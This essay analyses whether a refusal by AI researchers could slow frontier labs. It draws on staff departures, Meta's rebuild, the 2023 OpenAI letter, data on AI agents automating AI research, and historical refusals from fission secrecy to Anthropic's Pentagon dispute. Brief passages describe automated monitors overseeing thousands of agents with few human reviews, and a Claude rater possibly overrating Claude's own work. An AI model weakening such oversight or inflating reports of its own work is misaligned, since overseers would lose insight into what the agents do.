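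The people who left had contributed a lot to some of those models. Sutskever and Leike resigned the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the press had already reported on an OpenAI reasoning project in November 2023. A lab's releases in the first months after a departure therefore show little about how it manages without the people it lost.

The results a year later are more informative. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was only 3.1 points ahead of the best model from any other lab, xAI's Grok 4. The smaller lead fits the pattern seen after scientists died, when their collaborators felt the loss of their ideas only years later. But a simpler explanation is that rivals had learned to build reasoning models themselves. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had published its method for building them in January 2025.

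OpenAI also had deputies ready to take over. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, had already run many of the company's most important projects, according to Altman. In a collective refusal, deputies like him might stop work too. Many of the researchers who left had worked on safety, so losing them would do little to delay the next model.

### The leavers' new companies

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which raised $1 billion in 2024. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that SSI had released no model by January 2026. Sutskever had said that SSI might release nothing until it found a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful models safer. He had stopped competing on products but was still working on more powerful AI.

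Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and it raised about $2 billion that July. Its founders soon began to leave. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October. In January 2026 Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and two more researchers were reportedly leaving that week. By April, five of the founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left later. Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

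Kahn and Goldman suggest that new labs lose people because they cannot match the cash that Google, Meta and OpenAI pay, and because their shares are riskier and harder to sell. New labs may also struggle to get enough chips, and some have no product or clear business plan. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason people left Thinking Machines, and suggested that OpenAI may also have wanted to disrupt the start-up's fundraising.

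Training a frontier model had also become far more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the month Murati announced her company, took more than a thousand times as much computation to train as a GPT-3 model. When Anthropic's founders started, a young company could still afford to attempt a frontier model.

Despite losing so many founders, Thinking Machines released two models of its own in July 2026, 17 months after its launch. The better one, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, about what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier. These were the company's first models, so its standing can't be compared with an earlier one. It had also spent part of the 17 months on Tinker, a tool for adapting other developers' models.

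Many of these founders went back to large labs within a year or so, even though they had left prominent jobs, raised billions of dollars and owned part of their companies. Researchers who resigned in protest could expect similar offers. A refusal could quickly lose its most valuable members if they agreed with its aims but were not strongly committed to them.

### How Meta lost its Llama team

Meta released LLaMA, its first Llama language model, in February 2023 with a paper by 14 authors. Later that year the Wall Street Journal found that six of them had left or were about to, according to The Decoder. The same was true of eight of the 19 authors on the paper for OPT, an earlier Meta model. By the spring of 2025 only three of the 14 LLaMA authors were still at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*. Others had joined Anthropic, Cohere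 and Thinking Machines. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had co-founded Mistral, a French lab whose open models compete with Meta's, The American Bazaar reported.

The table compares Meta's best models with the best from any lab at the time, using Epoch AI's scores. The last column gives the number of months since another lab's model first scored at least as high.

| Meta's model | Released | Score | Best score then | Gap in points | Months behind |
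|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 126.2 | 12.6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 7.3 | 6 |

By July 2024, Meta had caught up to within one month of the frontier, even though it had already lost at least six of the original Llama authors. More compute helped, since Llama 3.1 used about 47 times as much training computation as Llama 2. Less than nine months later, Meta was seven months behind.

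The departures can hardly explain the whole fall. Between those two releases Meta's score rose by 4.1 points and the top score by 14.6, so Meta improved at a little over a quarter of the frontier's pace. In the formula, with a at 0.4, a lab would have to lose about 96% of its labour to slow that much if the elasticity is 1, and about 87% if it is 0.5. Eleven of the 14 authors left over two years, but by then several hundred people worked on Llama. Their leaving would have caused such a slowdown only if they had knowledge that nobody else at Meta had.

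Meta's lack of reasoning models is a better explanation for its gap. The best model without reasoning training, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 4.6 points more than Llama 4 Maverick. The remaining 7.0 points of the gap were between GPT-4.5 and the best reasoning model. Maverick also used only about a seventeenth of the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Losing good researchers may have made Meta slower to see the importance of reasoning models, but a poor decision by managers would have produced the same result.

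### How Meta rebuilt

Meta's recovery is the best available test of how fast a frontier lab can replace its people. In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began reorganising its AI work. The company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to CNA's *Meta unveils first AI model from superintelligence team*. Zuckerberg often personally recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026). Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research for 12 years, left.

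The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the reorganisation began and a year after Llama 4. Meta said it had rebuilt its methods and software from scratch in nine months. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, and ranked it among the top five models, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

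These scores may overstate the recovery. Meta acknowledged weaknesses in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, suspects that the model is less useful in practice than its results suggest, because the new team hasn't yet mastered post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. The true gap was also probably larger than six points, because Epoch AI's list doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a day earlier. However, Meta described Muse Spark as small and fast by design, so it may not have been the best model the team could build.

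Either way, a new team brought Meta back to about five months behind the leader, and the gap was roughly the same in August. In the earlier illustration, a lab recovered a tenth of its original labour each month. At that rate, it would replace its entire staff in ten months, about as long as Meta took.

Meta had great advantages, though, because it kept its chips and much of its staff and could spend more than almost any other company. Its $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI also bought a large share of that business, so only part of the money was the price of the team. But the amount shows how much a company may pay to avoid a shortage of good researchers. Such a company should be willing to make a modest concession to prevent a refusal, though it might prefer to spend the money on replacements.

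Several of the prized recruits on Meta's new team soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Tulloch, whose package The Next Web put at a reported $1.5 billion over six years, was leaving in September 2026, less than a year after he arrived. He had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Someone who finishes a project before resigning does much less damage than someone who leaves halfway through, so ordinary departures probably understate the harm of a sudden stoppage.

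Meta filled its posts largely with people who already worked at frontier labs or had recently left one. Most of these hires would have been unavailable if staff at Meta's rivals had joined a collective refusal.

If five labs each employed 200 experienced researchers and 800 of those 1,000 researchers stopped work, 200 people would remain for 1,000 posts. One lab could fill all its posts by hiring everyone still working, but the other four would then have nobody. Higher pay would increase the total only if it persuaded strikers to return. The labs would have to train newcomers, and Meta's ten months don't show how long that would take.

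### The threat at OpenAI in November 2023

The largest resignation threat at a frontier lab would also have moved the work to another company. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. The staff had no union, but by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

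The signatories were risking little, because they had jobs, colleagues and chips waiting elsewhere. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees," they wrote in the letter, which Data Center Dynamics quotes. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them.

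The offer therefore raised p, the chance that staff would carry out the threat, to nearly 1. H was also very large for the board, because a company that lost nearly all its employees could hardly have kept developing its models. Altman returned within days.

But the harm to OpenAI would have done little to slow AI research. The staff would have brought their tacit knowledge to Microsoft and kept their teams intact. Setting up their software again and arranging access to chips and data might have taken weeks or a few months, after which they would have resumed the same research for a richer employer.

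A threat to stop altogether would be less believable than this one unless somebody guaranteed hundreds of researchers an income for not building frontier models. Without that guarantee, each researcher would have to weigh lost pay and shares against the chance that enough others would join. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many would take part in a refusal meant to slow AI, though it does show that staff at one lab can agree on a demand very quickly when they want the same thing.

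### People who move and people who stop

Epoch AI's top score rose steadily, with no obvious break, between September 2024 and June 2026, a period that included Murati's departure, Meta's hiring drive and the return of the Thinking Machines founders. If losing researchers slowed the labs that lost them, other labs made up for it quickly. But one would expect a steady trend when researchers change employers, because the field's total labour stays about the same.

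Moves between labs can therefore show the effect of breaking up teams, which seems to have been small for the field as a whole. They can't show what the field would lose if the same people did no frontier work at all. People who left the industry would be better evidence, but there are few of them. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI. Leike, by contrast, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. A handful of resignations, mostly by safety or policy staff, would hardly affect the index even if everyone who left were very good at their job.

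The departures are evidence against the hope that a few famous researchers could stop a lab by leaving. OpenAI lost its chief scientist and its chief technology officer within five months and still built most of the record-setting models of the next two years. A refusal by a dozen well-known people would probably do no more harm than those departures did, unless their deputies and the engineers who run training joined them.

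## Could AI systems do the refusers' work?

Even if every deputy joined a refusal, a lab could give some of the work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research is done by agents. Both companies sell these agents and chose what to measure, though METR has checked some of Anthropic's figures from inside the company.

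### What the companies measure

Code is the easiest part of the work to measure. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure doesn't show how much faster research goes, because a model may write code that a person would not have bothered to write. Anthropic said that an eightfold rise in code output overstated the gain in productivity, according to The Decoder, and the median answer in a survey of 130 of its staff was a fourfold gain.

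Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index in September. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over.

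The ratings use an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. None was at AL5, so a person still had to give the instruction and judge the result.

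Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to rate AI work is a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A Claude model that overrates Claude's work would inflate the index, but this bias could explain the whole rise between February and August only if it were far larger in August.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure success, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review its staff's sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain,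 which overstates the agents' success rate if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

A follow-up on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), covered March to October. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the rise could come from better delegation.

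Use of agents grew even faster than their success at tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May.

### Has research sped up?

None of these counts measures how much sooner a better model arrives. To estimate this, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' scores, compute figures and about 15 interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR was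 confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

This estimate is higher than Anthropic's own. In September the company had found no sustained doubling of its pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later one on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's equivalent figure is 1.9 because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

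Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that the index behind the 1.9 figure may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's version of the same index shows a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 for the field as a whole.

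Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. In October, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, but the claim is closer to a doubling than it looks. In the formula for research speed, with a at 0.4, twelve times the labour makes research 2.7 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 1.6 times as fast at 0.5. Research supplies two to three fifths of total progress, so models would improve 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast at 0.5. METR's central estimate therefore fits an elasticity near 1 better, although its range is too wide to exclude 0.5. A near-total stoppage would delay a lab less at an elasticity of 1 than at 0.5.

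Cunningham and colleagues study whether such a speed-up could sustain itself. Suppose each doubling of a lab's efficiency doubles the research labour its agents supply. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, it also takes longer, and the acceleration fades. If it takes one and a half times as much work, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A shortage of chips could hold back the agents in either case. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the assessment.

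### Where agents still need people

The effect of a six-month refusal depends less on that feedback than on what agents can do when it begins. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July. By October, agents finished about a third of such tasks unaided. They would probably finish a smaller share of the refusers' tasks, because people tend to keep the hardest work for themselves.

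| Kind of work at OpenAI | Share that agents complete unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to serve models | 25% |

The top row implies that a refusal would be less effective where it seemed strongest, in the upkeep of training runs. However, the remaining fifth may include the unusual faults that ruin a run. Agents also teach newcomers some of what they used to learn from colleagues. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the office hours where some teams help researchers fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. A replacement could therefore learn faster than one hired a few years ago, even if the experts refused to teach.

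AI agents are much weaker at deciding what is worth doing than at engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result on one of the papers. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but the failure fits what the labs' staff say.

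Pre-training researchers at OpenAI credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still attributed every idea they named to people, Infobae reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

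It is unclear how long people will keep this advantage. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web. But newer models score lower than older ones on Anthropic's test of taste in safety research once the testers remove a shortcut, and some OpenAI models score below chance. Zvi suggests the answers may partly be matters of opinion, in which case the test would measure agreement with Anthropic as much as judgement.

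OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the most advanced coding agents. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If those two losses would slow the team equally, the weight of labour, a, is about 0.4 whichever elasticity one assumes, the same as in the worked case. The answers also imply that if 40% of the staff refused to work, a team with agents would work about as fast as a full team without them. The respondents were guessing about a hypothetical choice that involved losing their own colleagues.

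### Is the window closing?

Lovely calls for early action because a lab that fully automates AI research can buy chips instead of employing its most expensive workers. Researchers would lose their leverage first, and everyone else would lose theirs later. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, warns that AI workers "may never have this amount of leverage again". On this view, researchers who refused to work in 2028 might have nothing left to withhold. Zvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's index in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and is close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the extrapolation is based on only a few months of Anthropic's own measurements, and the last tasks to automate are probably the hardest.

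The reply is that automating most of the work makes the people who do the rest more important, because the slowest remaining part of a process limits its overall speed. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

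Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and each project takes 100 days of one person's work, so the lab completes one project a day. AI then takes over 90% of the tasks, so each project needs ten days of human work. With enough chips, the same 100 people can complete ten projects a day. The last column shows what happens if the lab has only enough chips for two projects a day.

| Researchers still working | Before automation | 90% automated, ample chips | 90% automated, chips for two projects |
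|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 project a day | 10 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

With ample chips, each researcher who stops reduces the lab's output by a tenth of a project a day, ten times as much as before automation. That supports the reply. But a lab that loses half its staff still works five times as fast as it did before automation, and 90 of the 100 researchers would have to stop to return it to its old pace. When chips are the limit, the first 80 researchers can leave without slowing the lab.

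Researchers can therefore lose their leverage well before AI can do every task. If the lab never has chips for more than two projects a day, it has people to spare as soon as agents do more than half of the work. METR (2026) made the related criticism that an earlier Anthropic risk report had overlooked the chance that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

The evidence from late 2026 suggests that chips are not yet the main limit on labs' progress. Using AI could hardly have doubled Anthropic's pace if chips alone had set that pace. But Anthropic is already short of compute, and its AI agents use some of what it has. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A refusal would probably slow a lab more while human work is still scarce than after chips become the main limit. Alexander and Lovely are therefore right about the urgency, even if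 full automation takes much longer than they fear.

The example also assumes that anyone in the lab can do any of the remaining tasks. If only ten of the 100 could do them, the other 90 would have no leverage. Ten people can agree to refuse more easily than 100 can, but a company can also more easily persuade them, promote them or offer them more money.

### What people could still withhold

Choosing research directions is the most valuable work left to people. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. This work is also well suited to a concealed strike. But the strike would take effect slowly, because a lab can work through its existing ideas for months and take others from rivals' papers and new hires. The most senior people choose the most important directions, and they have the most shares to lose.

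Supervising agents is a larger job. Many agents run at once, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A lab without enough people to check the work would have to run fewer agents or accept more errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude's coding tool, in which people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. An inexperienced replacement would therefore get less out of the same agents than the expert who refused.

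Refusers who supervise AI agents for safety have much less power over the pace of development. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, nearly six for every employee. Automated monitors check the agents' actions, and only about 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers, Mint reports. If those reviewers refused, the agents could keep working, but the company would know less about what they were doing.

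Withholding approval for large training runs looks like the strongest form of refusal, because one decision can commit an enormous amount of compute. But only a few people make that decision, and most of them are executives who can pass the authority to one another. Blocking a single model may also just shift computing power to other models. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model in research for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers who refused to train one dangerous model would therefore also need to say how the chips it would have used should be used instead.

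### A refusal could speed up automation

A lab short of staff has more reason to automate, and it would already have the tools. Infobae describes an OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The sample is tiny and the respondents work for the company that sells the models, but the result suggests that managers would try agents first when an ordinary engineer walked out. Work that agents learned to do during a stoppage would stay automated afterwards, so a failed refusal could leave staff with less power than before.

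Staff could instead refuse to build AI that automates AI research. Alexander suggests that organisers start there, because AI that improves itself would also take over researchers' jobs, which might persuade colleagues who don't worry about safety to join. Staff would have to act together, because one team that kept building research agents could supply the whole company.

Nobody has yet observed a refusal speeding up automation. Higher spending on agents at a struck lab would prove little, because the median OpenAI researcher's daily use rose 62% between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices, without any strike. Comparing the teams that lost people with similar teams that didn't, or the lab with its rivals, would give better evidence. If the shortage were driving automation, agents' success rate without human help would rise faster in the refusers' kinds of work than in others.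 The lab would also merge more code that nobody had reviewed and move chips from serving customers to running its own agents. Releasing a model on schedule despite the missing staff would be stronger evidence that AI had replaced them, provided the lab hadn't hired people or cut other projects.

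## Who took up work that other researchers refused?

Researchers who never joined a refusal may still do the work that AI agents cannot. Physicists tried to keep nuclear discoveries unpublished in 1939, biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, Google gave up a military contract in 2018, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Each time, other people were free to do what the refusers declined. Apparently everyone kept the biologists' pause, but one of the two companies was replaced by another supplier within hours.

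### Fission research, 1939–1940

In December 1938, researchers discovered fission, in which a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb. He proposed that physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark share their results privately and publish nothing until they were sure that publication would do no harm.

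Leo Szilard nearly succeeded in persuading physicists to withhold their fission research, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar work at Columbia University, at first dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" But in March 1939 he accepted a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

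Only two groups were then doing the key experiment, detecting the neutrons that fission releases. The other was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, and it refused to keep its results secret. The French physicists believed in open science, but they also had practical reasons. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, and if others published first, they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy, and an inaccurate American news release made it look as if the important facts were already public.

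On 22 April 1939 the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes. The pact had delayed the Columbia papers by a few weeks but had not delayed the French work.

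A second attempt to keep fission research secret, in 1940, worked. Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons and keep the reaction going. In June two Berkeley physicists published a step on the route to plutonium without realising its importance, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then got journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee passed the harmless ones and held back the rest. The government took no part. In April, when Szilard asked a federal committee for help, an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

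German physicists measured carbon for themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The episode shows how much a rival can lose by missing one measurement, but it gives little evidence about what happens when the leading group stops work, because the Americans hid their results and continued their research. Frontier labs already keep their best methods secret, and those methods would reach other labs more slowly if researchers who refused to work also kept quiet about what they knew.

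### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the early 1970s biologists could insert it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply, and some worried that a dangerous new bacterium might escape. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, asked for advice. The biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists in April 1974 to discuss the request. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they called on biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. These included experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or join animal-virus DNA to DNA that copies itself.

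Many scientists objected to the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Full compliance is difficult to confirm, since a secret experiment would have been hard to detect. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines that let the work resume. The refusal delayed the paused experiments by about seven months.

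The biologists who stayed out of this refusal thought the danger was exaggerated. They had the skills and equipment to do the work, but they depended on the same journals and grant committees as the colleagues who had called for the pause, so anyone who broke it would have struggled to publish the results. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, made safety rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Those rules came after the pause, so they can't explain why it held, although researchers may have expected the funder to side with Berg's group.

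Almost nobody outside the universities was there to take over the work, either. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the pause, but Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976. If Berg's letter had come out a few years later, its signers would have had to persuade companies whose investors were waiting for a product.

### Project Maven, 2018

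Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 to automatically find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google was an early contractor. According to Al-Monitor (2026), more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, several engineers resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

Work on Maven continued without a break after the 2018 protest. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, gives the fullest account. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its work on them. By then Microsoft and Amazon had taken on Maven work, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, was building a platform that showed Maven's detections alongside other intelligence.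 Palantir had started building it in 2018, when Maven also spread to more than 60 sites.

Google was easy to replace because its contribution was not unusual. Before Maven began, a start-up had trained a demonstration model on drone videos for $120,000. Maven's early detections came from several suppliers and were wrong more than half the time, so a substitute did not have to be very good.

The protest may still have delayed the Pentagon. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a Maven team member wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Kraus reports no evidence for this beyond the opinion of the team member, who was defending a programme he had worked on. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's platform for targeting in 2020, a year after Google left, and by May 2022 the corps was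 regularly passing the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine.

Since then the programme has grown far beyond what Google's staff objected to. During the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the system a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

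The Pentagon had easily replaced Google with Palantir, but it came to depend on Palantir. Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that the Pentagon had published a notice in 2023 justifying the purchase of Palantir's software without competition. Palantir's engineers could therefore have done more damage by refusing in 2023 than Google's did in 2018. A refusal has the most force once the customer has built its operations around the work, but by then the people refusing have already done most of it.

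### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

The Maven Smart System used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude onto classified networks, and Anthropic was the first frontier lab to work on those networks. Anthropic was therefore in a much stronger position in 2026 than Google had been.

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that existing AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what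 AI could do with data the government can buy.

Amodei promised to help another provider take over smoothly and to keep Claude available on the terms he had proposed for as long as the Pentagon needed it (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). His refusal therefore did the Pentagon almost no immediate harm.

The government punished the company anyway. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

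OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, hours after the government moved against Anthropic. The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", nearly the phrase that Anthropic had refused. That makes it debatable whether the agreement's conditions were functionally identical to those the Pentagon had just rejected, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) claimed. OpenAI said it would enforce its limits on use by running the models only in the cloud, where its own software could check for violations. Lovely considers the companies' guardrails easy to get around.

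On 1 May, nine weeks after Anthropic's refusal, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements "for lawful operational use" with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Google and OpenAI made these agreements even though, according to Lovely, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI had signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight.

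Signing a replacement took much less time than installing one. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. After the new agreements, CSIS reported that it was unclear which companies' models, if any, would run in the Maven Smart System. The military kept using Claude during the delay, including in the war in Iran, and Claude was still supplying Maven in April. Michael also promised never to rely on a single model again, so the next company to refuse will have less leverage.

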